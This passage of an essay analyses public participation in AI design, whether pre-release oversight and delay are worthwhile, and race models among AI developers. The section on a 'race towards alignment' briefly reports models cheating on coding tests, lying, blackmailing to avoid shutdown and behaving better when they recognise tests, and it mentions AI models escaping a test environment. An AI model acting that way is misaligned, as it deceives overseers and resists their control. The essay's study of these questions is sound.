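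This is good evidence that public input need not reduce capability, but weaker evidence that it improved the product. Anthropic's staff could have written a rule about disability themselves, although they hadn't, which is a point in favour of asking the public. The researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left it to the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also didn't study whether people were any better off after using the public model for a month.

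### Agreement in general and disagreement in particular

Most of the statements on Polis were uncontroversial. Huang and colleagues measured division on a scale from 0, where everyone agrees or everyone disagrees, to 1, where votes for and against are equal. The median was 0.25, the score for a statement that 85% of people agree with, 10% disagree with and 5% pass on.

People want different things from AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbots from people in many countries, and calls the consensus behind a single aligned model an illusion. People openly disagree, for example, about how human a chatbot should seem and how many subjects it should refuse to discuss. Even people who agree that an AI should be unbiased can find it hard to agree on whether a particular answer about abortion is biased.

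OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave.

People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences. Its rankings may have matched people's because of that data rather than because of what the document says.

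OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes by having a model look for patterns and a researcher read the responses. The researcher noticed things the model missed, inferring from one conversation that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It didn't ask the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

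There may be good reasons to reject some of what people ask for. Someone who ranks four answers to a political question isn't thinking about what happens when a campaign requests a million of them. But the company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which ones counted, so participants supplied knowledge without gaining any power.

Involving the public more would take a lot of people's time. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a possible shortcut in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They used three methods to involve 746 Americans in dividing a budget between four AI safety priorities. In the first, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget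 alone.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for the direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. They rated the representative about as fair as speaking for themselves. These ratings again measure attitudes, and the experiment can't show whether any of the budgets were wise. None of the participants debated with another person.

In a further 5,947 discussions between simulated citizens, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent pulled the budget further towards its owner's wishes if the owner told it to talk more or cooperate less. Influence also depended on the model, and agents running on Claude had the most. Loud people dominate ordinary meetings too, but people represented by agents might also gain influence by paying for a better model.

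### The nearest hill

A different objection is that asking users only produces better versions of what they already have. Norman and Verganti (2014), in *Incremental and Radical Innovation*, compare user-centred design to climbing a hill blindfolded. The climber feels the ground in every direction, steps to the highest point within reach, and stops when every step leads down. Designers do much the same when they test small changes on users and keep the ones that help. They will reach the best version of the current design, but they can't tell whether a very different design would be better.

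One example is the video game console. Sony and Microsoft found in their research that expert players wanted better graphics, so both companies invested in faster processors and dismissed cheap motion sensors as useless. Nintendo used the sensors to make the Wii, which people could play by swinging their arms. The Wii had worse graphics, but it attracted whole families who had never thought of themselves as players.

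Norman helped to invent user-centred design, so his criticism of it is awkward for its defenders. He says he looked for a radical innovation that the process had produced and couldn't find one. Some radical innovations had come from new technology, and others from a new idea of what a product is for, as when Swatch started to sell watches as fashion accessories.

This is a list of cases, most of them successes. Norman and Verganti themselves quote an estimate that 96% of attempts at radical innovation fail, so ignoring users does not reliably lead to success. They also think user research is invaluable once a radical product exists, since such products are often expensive and hard to use at first. Language models fit this pattern fairly well. Researchers developed them without asking office workers what they needed, and human feedback then did a great deal to make them useful.

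Langrish (2014), in *Incremental Radical Innovation*, doubts that incremental and radical innovation are so different. He argues that evolution produced wings through small steps, and that many inventions that look like leaps have a long line of predecessors. A design that seems to require a leap may therefore be reachable by small steps. Norman and Verganti, in a reply printed alongside, say that a process that accepts only improvements can't reach such a design if some of the steps toward it make things worse. They add that they are concerned with the individual firm. Technology as a whole may get past a dead end, but that doesn't help a firm that gets stuck there, as Polaroid did.

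A better approach is to ask lead users, the innovation scholar Eric von Hippel's term for people who run into a need well before the rest of the market and have often built something to meet it. In *Performance Assessment of the Lead User Idea-Generation Process for New Product Development* (2002), Gary Lilien and colleagues compared projects at the manufacturer 3M that had sought out lead users with conventional projects there. The average lead-user project was forecast to reach $146 million in annual sales after five years, more than eight times the forecast for the average conventional project.

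Those are one company's forecasts, not sales. They still count against the claim that users can only suggest small improvements, and Norman and Verganti accept that lead users can sometimes point designers towards something radical. But the two sides mostly describe different people. Norman and Verganti's cases involve designers who studied typical users of consumer products, while the 3M study covers a few unusual users whom the company sought out. Neither provides much evidence about what happens when a representative sample of the public takes part. Lead users also don't support the argument from rights, because a company picks them for their ideas and not because its product affects them.

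### Who gets asked, and when

Companies usually seem to consult users after choosing a system's aims, when users can hardly propose different ones. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. The most common ways of involving outsiders were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), which usually happen late. None of the interviewees had worked out a system's aims with its users or the people it affects. Nearly all said that management, or the client's management, had set the aims.

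The reasons were mostly commercial. Fifty-eight per cent of those surveyed involved people in order to understand their needs, and 48% to make the product easier to use. Only 11% did it to give those affected some control. The choice of participants followed from this:

| Group | Said their system affects this group | Involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
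| The general public | 28% | 4% |

The delivery riders who lost their tips because of Tom's cheap dinner would be in the first row. When developers expected the system to affect such people, they were no more likely to involve them.

Some interviewees had tried to do more, but eight of the ten described possible conflicts between what outsiders told them and what the company wanted. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about the bad press. The same person said companies were reluctant to ask because "we're going to get answers we don't want". Ten interviews can't show how common this is, and most of the survey's respondents came from a paid online panel. But the interviewees were, if anything, unusually keen on involving people, so the typical company may well do less.

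Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which a company cites consultation that changed nothing as proof that its system is fair. They also worry that communities can be exploited, giving their time and knowledge and getting little in return. Abeba Birhane and colleagues raise a similar concern in *Power to the People?* (2022), asking who participation is mainly supposed to benefit. *The urban right to AI* similarly concludes from its eight projects that organisations can take the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda and the finished system. Proper participation is also expensive, as participants may need training, translation and pay.

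Some of these problems remain even when organizers mean well. Schneiders, Arcanjo and colleagues ran three public workshops on future AI agents, described in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026). They struggled to keep people engaged, find words that both experts and lay participants understood, and turn speculative ideas into something an engineer could build.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) try to design a process that gives citizens some real power. They start from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation. At the bottom, officials stage participation to justify what they have already decided. The middle is tokenism, where people can speak but nobody has to act on what they say. At the top, citizens share or hold the power to decide. OpenAI's exercise was tokenism by this standard, though Beltoft and colleagues stress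 that consultation can still be useful as long as nobody mistakes it for something else.

They propose a national AI model, with Denmark as the example. Any citizen could suggest a rule for the model's constitution or challenge an existing one, and a committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens would decide. If a disagreement persisted and reflected people's different positions in society, the constitution would include the minority's version beside the majority's, much as courts publish dissenting opinions.

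Malicious citizens could hijack the process. Beltoft and colleagues tested this by simulating 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. The constitution stayed at least 90% free of harmful rules in nearly every run until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert them. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, it stayed safe however many citizens were malicious. But the simulation assumes that no developer ever acts in bad faith, and critics of token participation question whether developers can be trusted with that much control. Giving developers more seats also leaves citizens with less power, as Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge.

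The simulated committee could also deal with only 20 items per round. Even when every citizen was honest, it ended with about 465 items still waiting. Roughly a quarter of the harmless rules that people had proposed never made it into the constitution.

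## The case that oversight delays benefits, and the case for accepting delay

Any check before release takes time, whether it is a public vote on a constitution or a search for security flaws. Meanwhile, people who would benefit from the product go without it. Critics of prior approval think governments routinely underestimate this loss. Supporters of a slowdown in AI accept the loss because they think releasing the most powerful systems too early could do far more harm.

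### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues for "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should normally be free to release a new technology without asking anyone first, and that the law should deal with any harm afterwards. Under the opposite approach, the precautionary principle, a government limits or bans a technology in advance because the risks seem too great. Thierer and Andrea O'Sullivan apply the argument for permissionless innovation to AI in *Counterpoint*, published in Communications of the ACM.

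Thierer and O'Sullivan argue mainly that a regulator can fail by allowing something harmful or by holding up something good, and that the public tends to notice only the harmful product. A family knows what to blame when a drug kills a patient, but may never have heard of a drug that was still awaiting approval when she died. They say that slow approval of misoprostol, a treatment for stomach ulcers, caused up to 15,000 deaths in the 1980s. They also cite a model of driverless cars from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, in which a 5% regulatory delay leads to 15,500 extra deaths and a 25% delay to 112,400.

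They would still hold developers responsible through product liability, consumer protection law and existing regulators. They also accept that some applications, such as "killer robots" and other threats to human existence, may need tighter control.

The point about unseen victims is good, but the numbers are less convincing. One useful drug that arrived late can't show whether an agency's delays cause more deaths than they prevent. The car figures depend on how safe driverless cars turn out to be, and on whether the time spent on regulation makes them any safer.

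The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that blocking an AI that would have saved people is a form of murder. But a badly tested AI can also kill people, and those deaths have to be counted too.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that safety is "largely an unknown for which society has to search" (quoted in Rinehart, 2026, *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*). Nobody can say in advance which technologies or precautions will make people safer. A society can try to predict and prevent harms, which Wildavsky called anticipation, or it can get better at absorbing and correcting them, which he called resilience. He preferred resilience because each correction makes the next one easier. A regulator who forbids a trial because it might go wrong also prevents people from learning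 from it.

Prior approval faces a serious challenge because early reviewers often can't foresee the harm they are supposed to prevent. But the alternative, trial and correction, works only if people notice the error, survive it and can still change course.

### A race towards alignment

Rinehart thinks AI supports Wildavsky's view. He argues that the competitive pressure to release new models, which people worry makes developers skimp on safety, has also given them strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

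His evidence comes from automated audits with a tool called Petri. One AI agent puts the model under test through a long, realistic scenario and tries to get it to deceive, flatter, sabotage or help with misuse. Another model scores the tested model's behaviour. Misalignment scores for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fell sharply during 2025, even as the models became more capable.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that he was nervous early in 2025 because Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. He reports that by September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Simple changes to the training data had large effects. For example, many earlier models had been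 willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic reduced such behaviour almost to zero.

These results show that alignment can improve during a race, but not that the race caused the improvement. Rinehart himself calls xAI "a different story altogether", although it competes with the same companies. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Leike thinks this explains little of Anthropic's progress, partly because removing some training data from Opus 4.5 made it less aware of tests and less misaligned. He doesn't vouch for other companies' models.

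Researchers also disagree about how much the audits tell us. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that try to appear successful at a task, which would eventually be catastrophic if nobody fixed it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have been better aligned, but finds the improvement too small for the higher stakes that come with their abilities. Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models do. Rinehart calls it an open question whether correction can keep up with capability, and sees no guarantee that the trend will hold for much more powerful models.

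In July 2026, hundreds of AI models escaped from a test environment and hacked a real company. One of the YouTube creators who signed Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* gives this as his reason for wanting AI to slow down.

### The case for slowing down

Team Human is a campaign for "a global slowdown through international agreements". It calls on governments to track the specialised chips that developers use to build the most powerful models, much as they track nuclear material. The United States, China and other major countries would agree to slow down together, and an international inspectorate would check that they did.

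The campaign advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers, but that number measures its potential reach, not agreement with it. More relevant is a poll it cites, in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The campaign also says the heads of the four leading AI companies have publicly called for a slowdown.

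In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked for a six-month pause on advanced AI research, but developers carried on. The institute has since gone further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The prohibition would last until scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public agreed to go ahead. Stuart Russell, another supporter, calls it a "proposal to require adequate safety measures" rather than a ban in the usual sense, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. It would still be the kind of prior approval that Thierer opposes, because developers would have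 to satisfy scientists and the public before going ahead.

Some supporters of a pause would let people keep the AI they already have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and leave current, safe applications alone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named a related idea, differential technological development, in 2002. The idea is that the order in which technologies are invented matters more than the date of any one of them, so a society should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones instead of speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. For example, it might build systems that detect and contain new diseases before anyone has an AI that can design a virus.

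This idea also provides a test for any proposed slowdown. If new paperwork delays safety researchers as much as everyone else, the dangerous technology arrives later but the world is no better prepared for it.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

Suppose a review delays an AI system by *D* years, and the system would have brought benefits worth *B* a year. The delay costs *D* × *B*. Suppose the work people do in that time also lowers the chance of a catastrophe by Δ*p*, and the catastrophe would destroy a future worth *V*. Lowering the risk is then worth Δ*p* × *V*. The delay breaks even when the two are equal:

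Δ*p* = *DB*/*V*

If the future holds 50 years of benefits, a one-year delay breaks even when it cuts the risk of losing them by 1/50, or two percentage points. The delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from 10% to 7%, but not if it cuts it only to 9%.

The answer depends heavily on what people could lose:

| Value at risk | Three-month delay | One-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years of benefits | 5 points | 20 points | 100 points |
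| 50 years of benefits | 0.5 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 years of benefits | 0.025 points | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

Most AI products belong in the top row or above it. One of Thierer and O'Sullivan's examples is a program that sorts photographs of restaurant meals, and no plausible mistake it could make would justify a year of review. People who want a pause are thinking about systems they would put in the bottom row. The two sides could therefore agree about the photo sorter, and even about the principle, but still disagree about the next frontier model.

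Higher stakes don't settle whether delay is worthwhile, though. If the future is worth a million years of benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, a change nobody could measure. If people learn nothing by waiting, Δ*p* is zero and the delay is a loss, however much is at stake.

Usually nobody knows beforehand how much people will learn during a delay. Suppose a year of safety research would lower the risk by six points if the research works and by nothing if it doesn't. If a year's delay must lower the risk by two points to break even, it is worth it only if the research has more than a one-in-three chance of working. Even successful research tends to produce smaller gains over time. If the first year lowers the risk by three points and the second by one and a half, only the first year of delay is worth it.

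Delay can increase risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the risk of using a powerful model, which builds up month by month, from the risk of moving to a stronger one. Slowing down without doing any safety research prolongs exposure to today's models and doesn't make the move to a stronger one any safer.

Gan also works out what a better-designed delay might achieve. In his scenario, an AI company puts all its computing power into safety research for a while, then develops its models at the usual pace. The late start sets the company back less than it seems to, because its computing power quadruples every year. A company that starts a year late can match its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety. Under a cautious estimate of what safety research achieves, this plan lowers the chance of catastrophe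 from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, or about eight months of benefits. The plan is therefore worthwhile if the future is worth at least one year of those benefits.

However, nobody has measured the 75% or the productivity of safety research, so both come from judgments by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, no plan can keep both the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month and the delay below a year.

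### How much risk prosperity is worth

The break-even formula measures the benefits of AI and the survival of humanity in the same unit. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares the two by examining how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth.

If AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year they use it, Jones finds that society should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. Ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to another rise in income.

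How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare, society should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should never start, under either assumption. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", but the conclusion depends heavily on them, and nobody knows the real ones.

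Medical progress raises the acceptable risk more than wealth does. In another version of the model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. If each doubling of income adds half as much to their well-being as the last, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth. Even infinite wealth raises the limit only to about 7%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Avoiding death from disease is worth much the same to a person as avoiding death in a catastrophe, whereas more wealth adds little to the well-being of someone already rich. That delay causes deaths is therefore a much stronger argument for speed than that it makes people poorer.

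Jones compares using AI with not using it, but leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. Houlden added this option in "The AI Dilemma" (2024). After correcting an error in his code the next year, he found that a pause is best in certain cases.

### Whether people can undo the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In its example, there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. If the disaster happens, half of the industries using AI can't go back to their old methods.

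Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance that one is still to come, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years. Industries where AI could do the least harm should adopt it first, and the others should follow as people become more confident. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year.

If AI raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable AI also does more damage when it goes wrong, so a better technology should spread more slowly. And when the eventual benefits are very large, waiting a little longer for them loses only a small part of the total.

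Companies left to themselves adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the harm it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong industries first. A social media platform, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that would be disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries until it has a track record in others, which could use it freely.

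In their model, people learn about harm simply because time passes. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that the harm shows up only when people use AI, and this assumption can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose every school in a country could adopt an AI tutor. Each year of use is worth +1 if the tutor is harmless and −3 if it is harmful, and there is a 35% chance that it is harmful. The first year has an expected value of 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.4, so a cautious minister would refuse. But after a year of use, the schools would know whether the tutor is harmful. If it is harmless, they keep it and gain another 1, and if it is harmful, they drop it. The second year is worth 0.65 on average, so the two years together are worth 0.25. The schools should adopt the tutor even though they expect a loss in the first year.

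If they could never drop the tutor, the second year would also have an expected value of −0.4, and they should not use it. Moving quickly makes sense when people can learn about harm only by using AI and can stop when they find it.

Acemoglu and Lensman use chatbots in secondary schools as an example of a technology that might be impossible to withdraw, even after teachers realised that it was harming pupils' learning. A trial in 20 schools would be easier to reverse than widespread adoption. In Gans's model, a small trial is unlikely to reveal harm because the chance of discovering it equals the share of society using AI, but a carefully designed trial could do much better. Discovering harm through use would not help with a danger like human extinction, because no one would be left to apply the lesson.

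### People who die while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might be able to cure many of the diseases that kill them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the people alive today count. He compares humanity to a patient considering dangerous surgery for severe heart disease, which is also dangerous to leave untreated.

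Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building that AI immediately would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. If the AI would give people only 60 more years on average, the limit is 33%.

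Those figures assume that people must choose between now and never. When they can wait for safety research, the best delay in Bostrom's model is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the initial risk of catastrophe, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, people shouldn't wait at all. Roughly, they should wait as long as each year's fall in the risk is greater than the share of people who die that year and would have survived the launch. For some typical values, the formula gives these delays:

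| Initial risk | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Delays are longest when research makes steady but modest progress, because waiting is pointless if research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it is extremely fast.

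The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year from the start, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. That rate would rise as today's population aged, so the difference matters less for long delays.

Bostrom's result also depends on whose interests count. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. The analysis excludes future generations. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that, if they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. Including them would move *V* from the middle row of the break-even table to far below the bottom row. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, takes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances, but Bostrom says his analysis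 doesn't support any particular policy.

He favours moving quickly until developers can build the most powerful systems, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing them widely. He thinks a pause would be most useful then because safety researchers could examine such a system directly and use it to help with their research. Before that point, they have to work on weaker systems and hope that the lessons carry over, so a few months with the real system could be worth more than years of earlier work. He would let safety tests determine the length of the pause, with an early release if the system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing.

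A pause can also go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. A pause can also fill researchers' time with box-ticking, push development into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Bostrom thinks a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions would avoid many of these problems, because its pause would end when a rival caught up. But he estimates that the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead.

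## The case that competition punishes developers who accept oversight

Unless a company is ahead of its rivals, it risks losing customers whenever it stops to check its work, even if the check would benefit everyone who uses the product. A lead of a few months lets it pause for about that long without falling behind.

### The homework tutor with a rival

The homework tutor from earlier had a 60% chance of being worth +10 to pupils and a 40% chance of being worth −10, so its average value was 2 if released at once and 6 after a perfect check. We assume for now that the company earns whatever its users gain and pays for whatever they lose.

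Suppose a rival is about to release a similar tutor without checking it, and has a probability *q* of taking the whole market while the first company runs its check. Checking then earns the first company 6 × (1 − *q*) on average, compared with 2 for releasing at once, so it stops checking when *q* is more than 2/3.

Users would still prefer the developer to check its tutor. If it does, they get the checked tutor, worth 6, with probability 1 − *q* and the rival's unchecked one, worth 2, with probability *q*. Their average is 6 × (1 − *q*) + 2 × *q*, or 6 − 4*q*, which is more than 2 unless the rival is certain to win.

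Companies rarely pay for all the harm they do. A pupil who has forgotten how to think through a problem, for example, can't easily claim compensation. If the company bears only a fifth of the harm, a bad design loses it 2 instead of 10, and releasing at once earns it 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. It now skips the check when *q* is more than about 0.13.

| Chance that the rival takes the market | Company earns by checking | Users get if it checks | Company that bears all the harm | Company that bears a fifth |
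|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 | Checks | Checks |
| 10% | 5.4 | 5.6 | Checks | Checks |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5.2 | Checks | Releases at once |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | Checks | Releases at once |
| 80% | 1.2 | 2.8 | Releases at once | Releases at once |

The rival has the same decision to make. Suppose the two tutors use the same technology, so that both are good or both are bad. If the companies release together, they split the market, and if one releases first, it takes everything. One company's average earnings are then:

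| | Rival checks | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Bears all the harm and checks | 3 | 0 |
| Bears all the harm and releases at once | 2 | 1 |
| Bears a fifth of the harm and checks | 3 | 0 |
| Bears a fifth of the harm and releases at once | 5.2 | 2.6 |

Companies that bear a fifth of the harm are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by releasing at once, whatever the other does, so they end up with 2.6 each instead of 3, and pupils get 2 instead of 6. Companies that bear all the harm are in a coordination game, in which each wants to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is checking or rushing. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about which of these games developers are playing.

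*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the prisoner's dilemma without a formal model. One company spends less on safety to move faster, and its rivals make the same cut to catch up. They all end up in roughly the same position as before, but with more dangerous products. Companies are more likely to avoid this if they trust each other, all gain a lot from cooperating, and all lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a company can't gain much by cheating or lose much by being the only one to cooperate. The tutor companies do badly on the last point, since a company that checks alone goes from 3 to 0.

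Drug companies also profit from speed, but Askell and colleagues argue that courts, regulators and customers keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by penalizing their failures. They expect this pressure to be weaker on AI developers, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm falls on people who didn't buy it.

Askell and colleagues also doubt that being first is always worth much. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think that latecomers often do better overall. If so, *q* is small and companies have little to gain by racing. Askell and colleagues therefore call their paper an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. In it they treat companies as caring only about profit, though they don't believe this is true, and they warn that describing companies this way can help to make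 it true.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled how careful competing teams would be if the first powerful AI decided everything. Each of *n* teams has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

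A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the difference between 1 and 1 − *e* matters only if the AI works. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

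*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to benefit from its own precautions. A higher *μ* makes it safer, since talent then counts for more and a team gains less by skimping. When *μ* is 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
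|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take them too.

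This model assumes a single decisive invention. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the model leaves out customers, courts and later products. It fits a race to superintelligence, if there is one, much better than it fits the market for AI homework tutors.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that having more competitors increases the danger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more to speed and less to safety.

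Giving every AI company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few companies but more dangerous when there are many, so it doesn't follow that governments should deprive companies of resources. The paper finds some merit in mergers and in a cautious public project, which is awkward for anyone who relies on competition to protect consumers.

### Whether a greater danger slows the race

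Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a certain number of firms, companies keep racing even when the danger is so great that reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains why in a 2026 article from their school, UChicago Harris. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe, spends billions on AI and asks for regulation may therefore be acting consistently.

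Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race. To simplify, suppose being first is worth *W* to a company and being second is worth *L*. Either way, a disaster that costs every company *D* occurs with probability *p*.

Releasing first: *W* − *pD*

Letting the rival go first: *L* − *pD*

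The difference is *W* − *L*, which doesn't depend on *D*, because a disaster ten times as bad would make both options worse by the same amount. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which companies release a system even though they expect to lose by it, and shows that this region grows with *D*. Smaller disasters that serve as warnings wouldn't end the race either, because the prize for winning would remain.

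The algebra is right, but it depends on *p* being the same in both lines. If waiting lowered the probability of disaster to *p*′, the advantage of going first would be *W* − *L* − (*p* − *p*′)*D*, and a large enough *D* would make waiting better. Waiting could lower it if, for example, the rival felt less hurried and tested its system properly.

In a model published by RAND, an American policy research organisation, two players decide before a race begins whether to speed up. According to Tan, both can settle on restraint once the harm from a misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the AI race has already begun, so each side has to assume that the other will keep accelerating. The two models make different assumptions about whether a rival would respond to restraint, so neither can settle that question.

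*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

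If both companies slow from top speed to *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A company that slows alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's full-speed progress still hurts it. In the simplest version, where the risk is the same however far ahead of safety the companies are, these two amounts are the thresholds that determine the outcome.

Suppose a company at top speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. The thresholds are then 5% and 10%:

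| Risk of disaster per year while ahead of safety | What companies starting level with safety do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race |
| 5% to 10% | Race if they expect a race, or keep to the pace of safety research if they expect restraint |
| Above 10% | Can keep to the pace of safety research, and no longer race whatever happens |

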